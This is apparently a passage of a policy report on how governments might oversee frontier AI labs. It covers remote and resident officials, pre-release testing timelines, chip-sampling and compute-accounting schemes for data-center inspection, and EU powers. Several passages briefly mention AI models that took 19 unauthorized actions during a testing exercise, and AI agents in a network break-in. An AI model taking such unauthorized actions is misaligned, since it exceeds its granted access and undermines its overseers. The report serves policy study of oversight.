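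Employees may warn a resident about something before he knows to ask, unless the lab restricts such conversations, as OpenAI does with its evaluators. In a lab where engineers work from home, the resident might rarely meet them anyway.

The resident can also check that the feed matches the lab's own systems. He could sit beside an engineer who opens the job list that the staff use, and see whether the feed omits any jobs. The remote official could ask for the same demonstration by shared screen, but, like the FDA's investigators, she would see only what the person at the other end showed her. This check doesn't require a permanent resident, since a few unannounced visits during the run would probably be enough.

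Both officials would be limited in what they could establish. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, involves more confidential information and looks at risks across the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. They conclude that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. A resident with a good feed might reach the second. He could make it harder for a lab to deceive the government, but he could not certify that no deception had occurred.

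Working on site ties a scarce expert to one building, while the hypothetical lab's chips are in another state and the run continues at night and on weekends. Officials with a remote feed could share the night shifts, cover several labs and notice when one lab's practices were unusual. The NRC group also warned that residents could spend too much time on errands for remote colleagues, and it expected partly remote work to improve morale and help keep staff. The FDA has found that the frequency and conditions of travel are among the reasons its investigators leave. An AI agency that let its experts live where they liked could recruit more widely and would reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

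The second foreign nuclear regulator's method may suit a training run best. A remote team would read the feed, and one or two officials would visit the lab when they needed to check the feed or get an answer in person. METR's current review of a real run at OpenAI may show how much the staff's explanations add to the records.

### Testing checkpoints without taking the weights

Neither official needs a copy of the model, since outsiders can query a checkpoint over a secure connection to the lab's servers. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can run some deeper tests the same way. They also describe safeguards that other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, permission to open only the files a reviewer needs, and logs of everything the reviewer does. The NRC group's advice that inspectors stop connecting from their personal computers would apply here too.

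Remote access can still leak a lab's secrets. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a tester who sees those probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. With access to the model's internal calculations, a skilled attacker might reconstruct some of its weights. Tests that need the deepest access therefore belong on the lab's premises, even if officials do everything else remotely. Specially sealed hardware might eventually allow more of this work from a distance, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

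Their paper also proposes three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous abilities:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal information, such as the topics its safety training covered | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
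| AL2 | Also see some internal values and retrain the model on their own data | Substantial information, including how the company ran its own tests | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | See all the internal calculations and change how retraining works | Comprehensive information, including full test reports and transcripts of attempts to defeat the safeguards | A step change in abilities, or a decision to deploy that depends on the result |

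These levels describe tests of a model, so they don't cover most of what the two officials would read, such as job records, approvals and staff messages. Brundage and colleagues come closer, because their proposal would let auditors interview staff and see information about training, the allocation of computing power and the company's governance. The officials would need very detailed information about how the lab trains and tests the model, but for most of the run they could manage with AL1 access to the model itself, since they can read transcripts without the weights. Four companies shared their models' raw reasoning with METR, an outside group, in early 2026.

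Time is a harder constraint than distance. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. If testers received the checkpoint from day 70 of the hypothetical run, they would finish around day 98, after the lab had trained the model for another four weeks.

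## Government testing before release and the speed of new models

Two government bodies already test some models before companies release them. One is the Commerce Department's testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the other is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their record shows how well official review can keep up with the labs. Neither can make a company hand over a model or wait for a result.

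### What the testers receive

CAISSI works through voluntary agreements. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies agreed to provide major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests. In May 2026, CAISSI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticized the arrangement for concentrating on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and for depending on the industry's cooperation.

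AISI also relies on companies' consent. It often gets an early version of a model and can test some models without all their usual protections. In the July exercise that went wrong, it had turned off important filters against hacking, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

Testers rarely get much time. The table draws on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with help from Claude and spot-checked. It covers only tests with published durations, so it may not be typical of the industry.

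| Model | Release | Tester | Documented access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
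| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISSI | One week, with at least two or three days spent attacking the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISSI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5's testing period came close to the 20 business days in the European code of practice. Even then, METR shared its preliminary results six days before release, which left OpenAI little time to act on bad results. Anthropic said AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice".

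Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and a second one two days later. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway. A government tester with three working days might well have found that it also lacked the time to answer some of its own questions.

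### How Washington held models back in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The signed version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes participation voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark and threshold to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

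The order's section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, but the order leaves agencies' existing powers in place. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic made four commitments. GovCon Wire, a trade publication, listed pre-release access and evaluation among them.

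OpenAI had shown the administration what its new GPT-5.6 models could do, and at the government's request it first released them to a small group of customers on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and received feedback. CAISSI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the models generally available on July 9.

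Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that no permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models. The official was right about the June order, but a company that had just watched Anthropic lose two products would have had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

The review may have improved GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He had an interest in praising officials who could delay his next model, but companies rarely volunteer that a regulator made them change something. The 13-day wait may also have done little to delay the full launch, because OpenAI had planned two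 more weeks of human testing before it.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and showed it only to participating companies. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models (those whose weights the company does not release) that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but neither condition is clearly defined. Companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log all access, and employees' use would be limited. If that limit applies to the lab's own staff, as Nolan inferred, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which no other American arrangement does. But like other reviews around release, it would miss earlier internal use.

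Smaller companies and American allies don't know the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access, which could matter to AISI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on September 10.

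Critics object mainly to the lack of approval criteria. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June, Dean Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get a model approved. He predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale within two weeks. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether those models passed a test or the companies negotiated well.

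### How quickly a verdict ages

If a review takes *R* weeks and the company produces a new version every *C* weeks, about *R*/*C* newer versions will exist by the time the reviewers reach a verdict. Anthropic's summer releases suggest that *C* is roughly six. Fable 5 was on sale by June 12, Claude Opus 5 followed on July 24, and more new models came out on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

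Models also improve between reviews. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)). If the best models could handle an eight-hour task at one of the FRONTIER Act's twice-yearly assessments, they could handle a task of about 25 hours at the next.

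| Length of review, or gap between audits | New versions by the end, at one every six weeks | Growth in the length of task models can complete |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2 | 1.05 times |
| 30 days (the voluntary framework) | 0.7 | 1.2 times |
| 90 days (the abandoned draft) | 2.1 | 1.8 times |
| Six months | 4.3 | 3.2 times |
| 16 months (the time six findings stayed open at Silicon Valley Bank) | 12 | 22 times |

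A 30-day review can therefore keep up with one company's major releases, but only just, and the 90-day review in the draft could not have. If a company had to wait for the verdict before selling a model, it would probably be using two newer ones internally by the time the verdict came.

Reviewers also deal with more than one company, since five have agreements with CAISI. If each company released a model every six weeks, CAISI would have three or four reviews in progress at any time with 30-day reviews, and about eleven with 90-day reviews. Some of those companies release major models less often than Anthropic does, but most releases include several models, so these estimates are not obviously too high.

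Smaller updates make *C* shorter. In August, weeks after the government had finished its review of GPT-5.6, OpenAI released new versions of two of its models, Sol and Luna. The July versions stayed in use in some products, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. OpenAI kept the new versions in the same high-risk categories for cybersecurity and biology, with the same safeguards. That may have been right, but someone has to decide how different an update must be before it needs a new review, and at present the company is best placed to judge.

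METR's figures come largely from software tasks, and a model that can work three times as long is not three times as dangerous. The growth matters most when testers find that a model cannot do something. If a model can break into a well-defended network, its successors almost certainly can too, but a finding that it can't may be out of date within months. A regulator that approves models because they lack dangerous abilities therefore has to keep repeating its tests.

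### Overseeing the company instead of each version

Findings about how a company works tend to last longer than findings about a single model. For example, a setup mistake at Anthropic's testing partner led to four break-ins. Testers examining each model separately would have treated every break-in as a new problem, while one inspection of the partner's setup could have found the cause. Similarly, a rule about who must respond to an alert, and how fast, applies whichever model triggers the alert.

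Ball's essay makes a similar argument for regulating the lab as an entity. Labs produce many models, and reaching a given ability takes less and less computing power, so a legal threshold based on a model's size soon goes out of date. He also expects future models to keep learning after release, so their weights might change daily or even differ between users. In the notation above, *C* would fall almost to zero and there would be no fixed version to approve. Bank supervisors can already oversee changing portfolios because they receive continuous reports instead of approving each loan.

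Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the most detailed recent plan for this kind of oversight. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a standing federal team for each large developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework meets a federal minimum. The second check addresses a weakness in Ball's proposal, under which private auditors would at first mostly test companies against their own promises. Ball accepts that criticism but thinks only the labs can currently write good standards.

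ARI would also have developers report quarterly on how far AI is automating their research, and report any important change within four business days. At METR's rate, the tasks models can handle become about 1.8 times as long each quarter, so the four-day reports would probably be more useful than the quarterly ones.

Officials who oversee the process lose a clear point at which to say no. A release has a date, a specific model and a company that wants something, so an official with doubts can ask for more time. A standing team would receive a steady flow of moderately worrying findings and might never decide that the latest one was serious enough to stop work, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

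The burden of proof also shifts to officials when they must intervene in work already under way rather than approve a release, so uncertainty lets the work continue instead of delaying it. ARI tries to restore a stopping point by requiring each company's framework to state when it would halt development or use of a model. It would also let senior officials issue an emergency order, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. To keep the order in force, they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such evidence is hard to get for a new model, since the main reason for concern is often that nobody has finished testing it.

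Officials can still block a closed model after its release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the export controls arrived, though its customers lost a tool they were paying for. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a review before release matters far more for these models. Yet the framework appears to exclude them. Including them would have limited effect on the Chinese developers who make many of the strongest ones, because those developers have little reason to volunteer for a review in Washington.

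Ball also objects to the cost of reviewing each release. Labs earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up, and he argues that every week of delay uses up some of that time. This is a strong argument against holding back one company while its rivals sell freely. It is weaker if every leading lab waits equally long, because none gains a head start, although foreign competitors would not wait. It is weaker still if the review overlaps with tests the lab would have run anyway.

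### Money, staff and independence

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If each specialist cost $250,000 in salary, benefits and overhead, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. That would be eight people for each of five companies, about as many as the smallest of the New York Fed's large-bank teams had in 2014. Testing is expensive too. OpenAI used 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6 alone. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, that would come to $1.4 million, or about one-seventh of CAISSI's annual budget.

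AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI, with a much smaller budget, had a week. Anthropic set both time limits, so a larger budget would help a testing body only if that body also had a right to enough time.

The shortage of people may be harder to fix than the shortage of money. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into industry. Ball argues that good auditors would need salaries far above government scales and large amounts of computing power at short notice, and that federal hiring and purchasing laws often prevent agencies from providing either. He favors private auditors and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, but other proposals suggest that the problem is real. ARI would consider using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules. The June order expands a federal program for hiring cybersecurity specialists, who could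 help test models' hacking skills but might not be able to judge a training run.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centers that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on the labs for money. They would also act as a check on the NSA director, who now both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The federation accepts that another layer of review would take time, which is a serious drawback when the whole window is 30 days.

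Government could also borrow lab employees for a fixed period through secondments. The OpenAI experts who stayed in Washington did something slightly similar, but they still worked for OpenAI and were there to answer officials' questions. A secondee under CAISSI's direction could tell officials which questions to ask, but would probably expect to return to the lab and might hesitate to embarrass it.

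CAISSI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April, the administration hired a director with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency is now acting director. Ball relayed reports that a stop-work order had kept the remaining staff from talking to other agencies for much of the spring. They were testing GPT-5.6 by early July, so any such order had ended by then, but the disruption came when the government most needed their advice.

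The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but the public would have trouble noticing softened or suppressed findings because CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

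An official stationed inside a lab would face the same problem, because the official would report to an agency that could ignore the reports under White House pressure. AISI is also part of a government, but it published an account of its own failed July exercise, including 19 unauthorized actions by the models it was testing. CAISI could start to rebuild trust by publishing its test results, without the details that would help an attacker.

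### Whether AI tools narrow the gap

ARI expects the government to run out of capacity before it runs out of skill, because the number of developers, models and risks will keep growing. AI tools are well suited to that problem because an agency could use them to run the same tests automatically on every new version, and use its few experts only where a score had changed. Ball imagines continuous audits that work this way. Agents that can design and run experiments might also have helped with testing Claude Opus 4.6, since Apollo Research lacked the time to develop new experiments.

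Tools help less with deciding what to worry about. METR's agents were often unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation. The labs also get the best tools first. They can speed up their research with unreleased models and far more computing power, so an agency whose staff became twice as productive might still fall further behind.

An agency would also have to choose whose model to use. The strongest models come from the companies it would examine, and a model might be lenient toward a newer version of itself or share its blind spots. Using a competitor's model would reduce that risk, but CAISSI would have to persuade a lab to let a rival's model read its transcripts.

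## Inspectors at data centers

CAISI and AISI can test a model only if a company gives it to them. A data center is harder to hide, because it is a large building with its own power supply, full of expensive chips. Some proposals would therefore send inspectors there to count the chips and check what the company does with them. Most of these proposals come from researchers planning for a treaty between rival countries, so they assume that a company or a government might cheat.

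### Why the chips are easier to find than the work

Inspectors can track 100,000 chips more easily than data and algorithms, which a lab can copy onto a few drives. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that electricity is a poor thing to track because it has so many other uses.

The chips also come from very few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could compare the chipmakers' sales records with the computing power that companies declare,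 and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

Many of the chips sit in a small number of places. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) By September 2026, Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. A government with more resources could probably find many of the sites it had not yet covered.

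Outsiders can estimate a data center's size without entering it. Epoch AI's researchers do this using news reports, satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Satellite images are useful partly because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

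Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think that nobody could easily hide more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

### Checking a sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design, which later researchers have built on, for governments to detect large, forbidden training runs without reading a company's data or taking its models. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the weights held in its memory, usually one piece of a larger model, and record a fingerprint of that copy. The developer would keep the data, settings and checkpoints from every large run. Inspectors could then check, with privacy protections,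 whether those records would have produced the fingerprinted weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that companies could not secretly stockpile them.

An inspector would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers against the company's list, collect the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. She could do this at the data center, or the company could ship the chips to a neutral site if it did not want her inside.

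Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s exceeds a legal limit by 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations over a year. The extra training would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total. Shavit assumes that a chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so about 95 percent of those chips would have saved at least one in any 30 days. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have about a 3.8 percent chance of revealing the run. If inspectors checked 60 chips over the year, their chance of detecting the run would be 1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰, or about 90 percent.

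Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to cover the whole world. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That would take 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. None of Shavit's inspectors would need to be stationed at a data center.

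The plan depends on security features that many existing chips lack. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so he would exempt some chips from the logging until someone solves that problem. A company could try to cheat by using the exempt chips.

### Sensors, neutral sites and resident inspectors

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how companies use large numbers of chips, and would combine several in case one fails. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people, through national intelligence agencies, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. They treat cameras in data centers and inspections for hidden chips only as supplements, because a determined cheater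 could get around them.

The equipment inspectors would need is not ready. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken leading chipmakers' security features, and precise monitoring might take millions of sensors or network devices, one for every chip. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and a project of that size would be difficult to keep secret. But the people who know what a training run is for mostly work for the lab, so this evidence would come more from its employees than from the data center.

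Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not today verify compliance with rules about computing in data centers, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their designs would put monitoring devices on a data center's network to make fingerprints of all its traffic. Two countries would then test the underlying data in a neutral data center, which they would build and guard together so that neither could see the other's secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that interviews and other evidence from people could support a treaty on their own.

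The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would rely most on on-site inspectors. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it started. Countries would move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities and update their declarations every 90 days. The treaty's technical body could monitor these sites continuously with inspectors, cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs. If it still could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

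Scher and colleagues cite the NRC's resident inspectors as a precedent, but want people on site for a different reason. They see inspectors as a temporary measure, because they think chip owners could currently defeat remote monitoring but expect secure hardware to make it reliable later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

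Inspectors at data centers would also be expensive. If constant presence takes five or six people per site, as GAO estimated for nuclear plants, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database would need 430 to 516 inspectors. Even then, they would cover less than half of the world's AI compute. The IAEA covers more than 700 declared facilities with far fewer people by using about 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals.

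Inspectors could also stay outside the halls. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors continuously monitor the gates of former missile factories. They weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-rayed some of them, but could not go inside the factories. Inspectors at a data center's gate could count chips arriving and leaving without learning what the customers were doing.

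### What an inspector on the floor can establish

An inspector inside the building can count the chips and match them to a register. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that each advanced AI chip carry a unique identifier, and that governments tell an international body where each one is. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Otherwise, a company could report 5,000 chips as broken and install them somewhere else.

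Power readings show roughly how hard the chips are working. The inspector's main job would be to make sure the readings are accurate by checking the seals on the meters and looking for cables or backup generators that bypass them. She can also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and check that the cameras work. These checks are good reasons to visit, but most don't require an inspector to stay on site.

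An inspector at a data center can't see which model the chips are running or who it is for, because, as Shavit points out, harmful and beneficial models need the same hardware.

It is also hard to tell training from inference, the use of a finished model, for example to answer customers. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. The treaty draft would therefore let officials limit the speed of these connections, so that a site could run old models but not train large new ones. AI Frontiers also suggests having human auditors confirm that a site can only do inference. Cables and switches are physical, so an inspector on site could usefully check them.

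The difference is less useful at a site with fast links, where a company can do either. Harack and colleagues note that classifying jobs reliably from hardware data is very difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. Reinforcement learning makes it harder, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is the same kind of computing as answering a customer. A lab could probably run those attempts at a site with slow links and send the transcripts to another site that adjusts the weights.

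Limits on training also do not address the harm that a finished model can do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorized development and leaves unauthorized use to later research. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether a company is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research toward a more powerful successor.

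### A month of compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the computing a site could have done with the computing its owner can explain. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month, they provide at most 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. The company declares the following uses:

| Use | Average number of chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 60,000 | 43.2 million |
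| Answering customers | 20,000 | 14.4 million |
| Research experiments | 10,000 | 7.2 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 5,000 | 3.6 million |
| Unexplained | 5,000 | 3.6 million |
| Total | 100,000 | 72 million |

The unexplained remainder is 5 percent. Suppose each chip can do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves about half of that, which Baker and colleagues describe as common. Each chip then performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the remainder could hide a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly an eighth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so a regulator enforcing that law might not worry about it unless it happened every month. It is also 13 times the limit in the treaty draft, which the unexplained chips could reach in a little over two days. A 5 percent error may therefore be acceptable under the FRONTIER Act but make the treaty's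 limit unenforceable.

The declared jobs need checking too, because a company could exaggerate how long they took. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the hours that a job should have needed:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (the chip's maximum operations per hour × the share of that maximum an efficient job would reach)

If the large training run needed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, an efficient company would have used about 36.1 million chip-hours. This company declared 43.2 million, and the extra 7.1 million brings the unexplained total to 10.7 million, or 15 percent of the site's chip-hours.

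There may be an innocent explanation. The run would have used that many hours if it reached 42 percent of the chips' maximum speed instead of 50 percent. Baker and colleagues report that this figure can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, hardware and programming. The inspector could ask why the run was slow, then rerun randomly chosen parts of it on trusted chips. She could also compare its power use over time with the pattern expected from such a job. But a company that programmed slightly better than the inspector assumed could finish the declared job early and use the time saved for something else.

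Most of this work is arithmetic on records, so officials could do it from an office once they trusted the chip count and the meters.

### Several sites and several landlords

Accounting for one building is not enough if a training run uses several. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Epoch AI's *Data centers* generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, so one of its entries may not match one training system. An inspector at one campus might see 20,000 busy chips and not know that another 80,000 elsewhere were working on the same model.

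Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that companies will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. They propose testing a random sample of small jobs, since a company that split a large run into a thousand pieces would have to get all of them past the inspectors. Officials would also need to pool records from every site, which is easier for a central office than for a resident inspector at one site.

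Renting adds another difficulty because a lab may use several cloud providers. A model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours in the example above. If the lab divided the work equally among four providers, each would see only 7 million. Each provider could report accurately without knowing that its customer had crossed the threshold.

Other customers' privacy limits what inspectors can see. A cloud data center may hold hospital records, bank data and the work of a lab's competitors. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors read the monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, and would strictly limit how much information they could take away. For military or intelligence sites, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Such exceptions may be unavoidable in a treaty, but they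 would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to classify its AI project as military.

### What cloud providers know and must report

A cloud provider knows who is paying, which chips the customer rents and for how long, since the industry usually bills by the chip-hour. It can also measure power use and network traffic. Scher and colleagues note that providers already do some light monitoring of their customers' computing, though this ordinarily reveals little about the model. Providers may soon know less, because newer chips offer "confidential computing", which can hide a customer's data and code from them. A contract can give the provider a larger role, as with Oracle's reviews of TikTok's code, but Oracle needed TikTok's agreement and source code.

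Governments have asked cloud providers for only some of this information. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal would not have covered American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires cloud and data-center companies to report serious security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. This covers a break-in but not a customer's decision to train a dangerous model.

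A broader rule could require providers to report every domestic or foreign customer whose use passed a set number of chip-hours. An agency could add up the reports for each lab and compare the total with the lab's own job records. Baker and colleagues think a provider could reasonably be expected to notice a violation before an international inspector would, and that its failure to report one might suggest it was involved. The rule would be weaker for a company such as Google that trains models on its own chips in its own data centers, because both sets of records would come from the same company. Inspectors would be more useful there because they could check the chips and meters independently.

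### Risks that stay in the lab

Data-center inspection is best at detecting large undeclared training runs and missing chips. It could also help enforce a pause, since inspectors can confirm that machines are off. It becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites to catch it.

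The research behind that improvement may need few chips. A group with 16 H100s could do 10²² operations in about a week, and the treaty draft would leave anything smaller unmonitored. The draft would restrict some research directly and use interviews and whistleblowers to find out who was doing it, methods that depend on access to researchers rather than data centers.

Guards and inspectors at a data center can prevent only some thefts of model weights. They can stop someone from walking out with a drive, but an employee with the right permissions could copy the weights from home. Shavit notes that after a forbidden training run, people could copy the model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

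An inspector on the data center floor would have seen almost no sign of the 2026 incidents. The power use of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in would probably have looked like that of any other test. Anthropic's faulty training setup would not have shown up either, because the chips were running the engineers' instructions correctly.

A government overseeing its own companies has little reason to station someone permanently at a data center. It can require the records by law, read the meters remotely and send inspectors without warning to check them. Resident inspectors make more sense between rival countries that cannot trust each other's equipment.

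## Regulators with legal access and no resident staff: the EU and California

The European Union and California already require frontier labs to hand over records, but neither stations an official at a lab. The EU has much stronger powers. Its officials can demand nearly everything a company's own staff can access, though only for a stated purpose and within a time limit. California mostly receives reports that the companies write.

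### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Since August 2025, developers have had to test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office on August 2, 2026.

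On its help site, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first choice for checking whether they follow the rules. If those fail, the office can use formal powers. Article 91, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), covers requests for information, and the European Commission's *Article 92* gives the conditions for evaluating a model.

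| Power | What comes first | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
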